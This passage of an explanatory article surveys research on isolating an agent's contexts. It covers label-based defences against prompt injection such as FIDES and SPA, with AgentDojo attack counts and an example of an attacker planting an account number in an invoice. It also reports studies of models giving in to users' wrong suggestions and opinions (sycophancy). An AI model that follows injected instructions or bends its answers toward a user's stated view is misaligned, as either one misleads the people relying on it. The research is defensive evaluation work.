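FIDES also attaches labels to data, recording whether it came from a trusted source and who may read it. A model's output gets the combined label of everything in its context. If the context includes one untrusted email, the whole reply counts as untrusted, whether or not the email influenced it. Before an important action, such as a bank transfer, ordinary code checks the labels and blocks the action if it would break a rule. This addresses chained leakage, because a label stays attached no matter how many times models rewrite the text.

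The protection worked in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with built-in attacks. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With them, none did. But the checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work, even when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks completed by GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
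| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

FIDES usually does better than just adding checks because it keeps untrusted text in variables, so the main agent's context stays trusted for longer. Some of its failures were intended, as when a task told the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file. Others happened because GPT-4o confused variable names. The reasoning model o1 completed 68% of the travel tasks. The version tested didn't enforce typed fields, so these figures don't show how those fields help or hurt performance.

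*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) keeps labels attached when an agent stores a result and uses it days later. On Monday, an agent might save an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. When the user asks it to pay the invoice on Tuesday, the account number is still labeled untrusted. In single-request tasks, label checks cut the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%, mainly because many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on outside information.

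Labels don't capture every form of influence. FIDES controls where data goes, but somebody who sees which tools an agent calls may still learn something about the data. If the shop's agent runs a fraud check only after angry letters, anyone who sees the check run can tell that a letter was angry. SPA also tracks how data determines which steps run, but it rejects more plans as a result.

For David, the main difficulty is that the translation depends on the surrogate threat. If the program labels ScamCo's call "surrogate", the translation gets the same label, so a rule that keeps labelled text out of the last call would block the translation too and leave the agent with nothing to respond to. Costa and colleagues mention a less cautious approach, which identifies the parts of the context that influenced a reply and regenerates the reply from those alone. That doesn't help either, because a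 translator can't work without the threat.

The developer therefore has to make an exception for the translation. The labels can still block everything else derived from the surrogate threat, but they don't show that the translation is clean. The exception is easier to justify if the translation is one item from a list of standard threats, which code inserts into a fixed sentence, than if it is a whole story in the translator's own words.

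## The same tasks run in one context and in several

Keeping earlier text out of the hand-off is useful only if separate contexts change the model's answers. Several researchers have run the same task in one context and in several, though with exam questions, reviews and moral dilemmas instead of threats. The results range from a large improvement to a large loss, depending mostly on what information the separate calls no longer included.

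### A user who suggests the wrong answer

An experiment from 2023 by Radhakrishnan and colleagues comes closest to testing the argument for separate contexts. The chat model they used shares its base with Claude 1.3, so the exact figures are history, but the design is still useful. The model answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, in three ways:

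- An ordinary chain of thought.
- Sub-questions in one context: the model writes a sub-question, answers it, moves on to the next, and finally answers the original question.
- Sub-questions in separate contexts: the model writes a list of sub-questions, such as when each band formed, and a fresh call answers each one without seeing the original question. The scaffold passes the answers back, and the model can put them into later sub-questions or drop any it no longer needs. A last call then gets the original question along with all the sub-questions and answers.

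They then added a sentence to each question in which the user says they think a particular option is correct, and always chose a wrong option. In another test, they left the questions alone but arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always A. For comparison, the model also answered directly after reading worked examples:

| Method | Normal accuracy | Change when the user suggests a wrong answer | Change when every example has the answer A |
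|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 79.7% | −16.6 points | −7.1 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | −21.3 points | −1.2 points |
| Sub-questions, one context | 85.6% | −29.1 points | −2.8 points |
| Sub-questions, separate contexts | 81.8% | −9.2 points | +2.1 points |

When the model split the question but kept all the sub-questions in one context, the suggestion did more damage than with an ordinary chain of thought. The model wrote every sub-question and answer with the suggestion in its context, so one biased step could bias the next. The loss fell to 9.2 points only when the model answered the sub-questions in fresh calls. The two methods of splitting also differ in their prompts and in how the model plans the sub-questions, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a 20-point gap.

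The remaining 9.2 points are unsurprising, because the suggestion was still in the context when the model wrote the sub-questions and when the last call gave the final answer. So the answer that Radhakrishnan and colleagues scored came from a context that contained the suggestion, whereas David's agent must decide without having read about the burning money. The researchers didn't measure how much each stage contributed. Deleting the suggestion from the last prompt would show this, since any remaining loss would have to come through the sub-questions.

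The test with the answer A showed no clear difference between the three methods, and the paper attributes the 2.1-point gain to noise. A chain of thought lost only 1.2 points, so separate contexts had hardly any influence to remove. The test was also less precise because it left out questions whose right answer was A, which removed half of the questions in the two sets with only two options.

In an appendix, Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested a subtler kind of pressure, in which users described their own views before asking about philosophy, politics or language technology. A model that ignored those views would disagree with the user about half the time. The tested model disagreed 4.7% of the time with a chain of thought, 5.2% with sub-questions in one context and 14.7% with separate contexts. The researchers don't count the improvement as a success, because the model probably just failed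 to write sub-questions that conveyed the user's views. But leaving those views out of the sub-questions is how isolation is supposed to work for a developer who wants to keep them from affecting a decision. The model still agreed with the user about 85% of the time, and a likely reason is that the last call had the user's introduction in its context.

### Reviewing work in a new session

A developer can also have a model check its own work in a fresh context, hoping that the model will detect mistakes more readily when the reasoning behind them isn't in that context.

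Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with 30 pieces of work in Korean that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, including Python functions, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. One function for counting business days, for example, treated Saturday as a working day. The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions, which made 360 reviews. The score, F1, combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its complaints that matched a planted error:

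| Where the model reviewed the work | Errors found | Complaints that matched an error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, with the work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session, with the work and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The first version of the study, from March 2026, reported that a new session containing only the work scored higher than all the alternatives. That result came from the first of three runs, in which the new session scored 37.2% and a first review in the original session scored 25.7%. In the second run, the new session scored lower than the original session, 25.0% to 28.6%.

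Song later excluded the third same-session run because 92% of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so nobody could confirm that the model had produced them. Without that run, the difference between 28.6% and 27.1% isn't statistically significant (p = 0.26). With it, the difference would have been significant, so the original conclusion depended on the excluded run.

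The new session scored significantly better than a second review in the same session, but the prompts differed, which weakens this result as evidence for isolation. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), an October reanalysis that adds other models, gives the wording for the second review, which was to concentrate on parts that the first hadn't mentioned. A model following this instruction will tend to leave out errors it has already reported, which lowers its score even if the earlier text does no harm. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the sessions' actual prompts weren't saved. The languages also differed: many of the reviews in new sessions were in English, while those in the old sessions were mostly in Korean.

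The comparison with a first review is also confounded, because the new session lacked both the original request and the conversation. When a new session did get the request, its F1 was lower than that of the first review in the old session, although Song didn't test this difference.

The experiment might also understate the benefit of a new session. According to the run logs, the model planted the errors in separate sessions, so the conversation that produced a piece of work may have contained no reasoning in favour of its errors. A new session is supposed to keep such reasoning from influencing the reviewer. An experiment with natural mistakes would be a better test.

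The reanalysis also compared which errors the reviews caught. For a pair of reviews, Song took all the errors that at least one of them found and calculated the share that both found:

| Pair of reviews | Errors found by both |
|---|---|
| Two in the same session as the work | 61.8% |
| One in the same session, one in a new session | 59.9% |
| Two in new sessions | 52.2% |
| One by Claude in a new session, one by GPT-5.4 | 46.1% |

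A review in a new session overlapped with one in the old session about as much as two reviews from the same kind of session did. This makes sense because a new session changes the context $c$ but not the function $p$. If the model lacks the information needed to identify a claim as false, starting a new session won't help.

One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, both shown only the work, together caught 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two new sessions of Claude. A different model therefore seems to add more than a second Claude session, but two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer.

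### The same questions with and without a history

Some researchers have removed only the history. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) studied how models judge patients whose behaviour may have made them ill. Two patients need the same scarce treatment, such as a kidney transplant, and one of them has, for example, drunk heavily. The model rates how responsible that patient is and says either who should get the treatment or that the choice should be random.

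In the main experiment, a model answered a whole series of such questions in one conversation, as a human participant would. Hosseini and colleagues then repeated the experiment for 19 configurations of 12 models, putting each question in its own prompt with the full description of the case but no earlier questions or answers. The models chose random allocation 83% of the time in conversations and 64% of the time with separate prompts, where they picked each of the two patients more often.

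Ratings differed significantly between the two formats in 72% of 130 comparisons across models and questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The true share may be lower, because the tests treat answers from the same conversation as independent, which they aren't. On a seven-point scale, the average difference was −0.04 points because increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. Ignoring direction, the average difference was 0.56 points.

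For the question they asked, Hosseini and colleagues reasonably conclude that their findings hold in both formats, because models still preferred random allocation and still judged patients responsible for their behaviour. But an agent that changes its decision in 19% of cases because of earlier questions is far from responding equally, which would be a serious problem for David. Missing information can't explain the change, because each model, unlike the reviewer in Song's experiment, had everything it needed to answer.

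Earlier text in the context hardly affects performance on some tasks. In *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025), models followed instructions for building a mental image. In one item, turning a capital D 90 degrees to the left and attaching a J to the bottom makes an umbrella. OpenAI's o3 averaged 3.18 out of 5 when it worked through all the items in one context and 3.11 when each item had its own, a difference that wasn't significant (p = 0.712).

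With only 60 items, the test could easily miss a difference of two or three tenths of a point. Still, one would expect a small effect here, because the letters and rotations determine the right answer, and seeing an umbrella in one item gives the model little reason to see one in the next. Earlier answers can more easily influence the model's response to a question with no set right answer, such as whether a heavy drinker should get a kidney.

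### What the separate calls could not see

Isolation also removes text needed to answer some questions. When no user suggested an answer, separate contexts lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 81.8% in the experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues. Some of the sub-questions made no sense alone. For example, a sub-question about when "the other band" formed doesn't identify the band without the earlier text. After a sub-question failed, the model sometimes generated nearly the same one again, which also went unanswered. This happened even though the researchers had refined their worked examples to prevent it.

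The effect of separate contexts on accuracy depended on how naturally the question splits. On two sets of multi-step questions, separate contexts beat direct answers by 6 and 4 points. On elementary science questions, they scored 85.7%, compared with 88.0% for direct answers. A question about why metal feels cold may not have parts that someone can answer separately.

Separate contexts also make a model depend more on its intermediate answers, including wrong ones. Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted a mistake into one step of the reasoning, had the model rewrite the remaining steps and checked whether the final answer changed. The answer changed in 9.6% of cases with a chain of thought, 28.7% with sub-questions in one context and 33.6% with sub-questions in separate contexts. Most of that increase came from the sub-question format. The researchers see this dependence as an advantage because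 it means the written reasoning explains the answer. It might be a disadvantage for a developer who expects frequent mistakes in the answers passed between contexts.

By a rough calculation, separate contexts give more correct answers overall only when more than about 35% of questions come with a wrong suggestion. Suppose a share $s$ of questions comes with a wrong suggestion and the rest come with none. A single chain of thought would then score $86.0 - 21.3s$, and separate contexts would score $81.8 - 9.2s$. The two are equal at $s = 4.2/12.1$. If users are often right, the threshold is probably higher, because a model that follows their suggestions will benefit from them.

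*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measures what happens when a model judges an answer without the material behind it. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information. A model that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. Once the model also had the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price per square foot.

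They compared three judges on a large set of such checks. Each judge's score was the average of the share of faulty items it flagged and the share of sound items it left alone, so guessing gives 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source text and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, so paying for a better model didn't make up for the missing text.

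Acting on such a judge's feedback can be worse than doing nothing. In a test of following instructions, a model's first answers met 84% of the requirements. Kumar and colleagues then had it revise them under different conditions:

| What the model received before revising | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Feedback from a judge that couldn't see the task | 70% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% |
| An exact list of the requirements it had missed | 90% |

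The feedback did nearly as much damage when the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements as when it saw none of the task. Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge, but in practice the detailed requirements might be in a system prompt that the judge doesn't see. On question answering, feedback from a judge without the source also made the answers worse, while on arithmetic the loss was small enough to be noise. Kumar and colleagues had used a theory of control systems to predict many of their results, but only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the bar they had set, so the measurements deserve more trust than the theory.

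A short hand-off can be enough. Judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many faults as they did with the full source. Hiding the right source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of faults found by 2 to 5 percentage points. This fits with the Shakespeare experiments, in which irrelevant text made models reason less.

However, the 11% was the part closest to the claims that the judge had to check, so whoever chooses the passages has to know those claims. The shop knows its refund rule in advance, so it can tell the first call to report the fault and the date of purchase.

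### A scaffold that drops the answer options

A large study of safety tests shows how hard it can be to tell why separate contexts changed a score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on questions about social bias, common misconceptions, agreement with the user's opinions, and when to refuse a request. In one arrangement, map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer the parts, and a last call receives the original question and combines the answers. This structure resembles the separate contexts of Radhakrishnan and colleagues, but it uses a single general prompt for splitting instead of their carefully chosen examples.

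Averaged over the models and tests, 75.9% of answers counted as safe with one direct call and 68.6% with map-reduce. On questions about common misconceptions, the share of correct answers fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. Longer reasoning didn't cause the drop. A chain of thought changed five models' scores on 200 questions by −0.4 to +5.5 points compared with a direct answer, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points.

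Most of the questions were multiple choice, but the inputs to the calls that answered the parts rarely included the options. In a sample of 150 runs, signs of answer options appeared in 75 of the original inputs, and in 0, 3 and 5 of the inputs to the first, second and third separate calls. The last call then had to choose an option from answers that other calls had written without the options in their input.

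In the February 2026 version of the paper, Gringras put the options back into every separate call and recovered 40% to 89% of the loss in four of the models. Gringras attributed this share to how the tests measure safety, and the remaining 11% to 60% to "genuine alignment effects". Gringras also reported that map-reduce made no difference when the question format stayed the same, and concluded that the scaffold didn't disrupt the models' judgement about safety.

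The October version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* keeps the main result but withdraws this division. Putting the options back now recovers 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none of the 7.5-point loss for Llama 4. Gringras explains that the separate calls also received an instruction to consider the options, so any remaining loss could have several causes. In the test that kept the format constant, every call contained the whole question. That test therefore showed that asking several times and combining the answers does little harm, but it couldn't show what happens when calls contain only part of the question.

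A change of format also can't explain the drop in score on misconceptions. Models scored 5.7 points higher on matched questions without options than with them, although a different scoring method may account for some of that. If the separate calls had only turned a multiple-choice question into an open one, the score should have gone up. More probably, information was lost when the model split the question, or when the last call had to match partial answers to options that the other calls had never seen, but the experiment doesn't show which.

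The results on agreement with the user's opinions are the most relevant to unwanted influence. Map-reduce lowered the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's rate by 18.8 points. The average effect across models was close to zero. The last call included the user's opinion in every case, so the scaffold changed the text around the opinion without removing it.

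### Which tasks gain and which lose

A task is a good candidate for isolation if the earlier text pushes the model toward a particular answer and the next step doesn't need that text. Sub-questions about dates are a good example, because looking up when each band formed doesn't require knowing which one the user favours. Long series of separate cases, such as refund requests, comments to moderate or patients to assess, are even better candidates. Each case comes with its own facts, so a fresh context removes the earlier verdicts and loses almost no information the model needs.

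A task gains less from a fresh context when it has a definite answer and the earlier text is unrelated to it. A fresh context may still help if the history is long or full of mistakes, as in the running-total experiments, but o3 didn't need one for the mental-picture tasks. When a model reviews its own work, the evidence so far doesn't show that a new session works better than a single review in the old one. A review by a different model looks more promising.

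Separate contexts do harm when the next step needs details that the previous step left out because their relevance wasn't yet clear. This applies to checking an answer against its sources and to answering one part of a question when its meaning depends on the other parts. It probably also applies to open-ended work such as finding a fault in a large program, where an earlier remark may turn out to matter. A developer might then do better to keep one context and use a fresh one only for the decision that earlier text could bias.

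David's agent is in a better position than most of these systems. The call that makes the decision receives a complete story, so it is more like the healthcare check than map-reduce. Its context also never includes the original threat, whereas the last call in the experiments by Radhakrishnan and colleagues and by Gringras still had the user's suggestion or opinion in its context.

However, the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well the agent would match its usual behaviour. For the 2023 questions, any change that produced more correct answers was an improvement, but for David, a change from the usual behaviour in either direction is an error. The right comparison would be to run the same detection, translation and response prompts in one context and in three, and see which comes closer to the usual behaviour.
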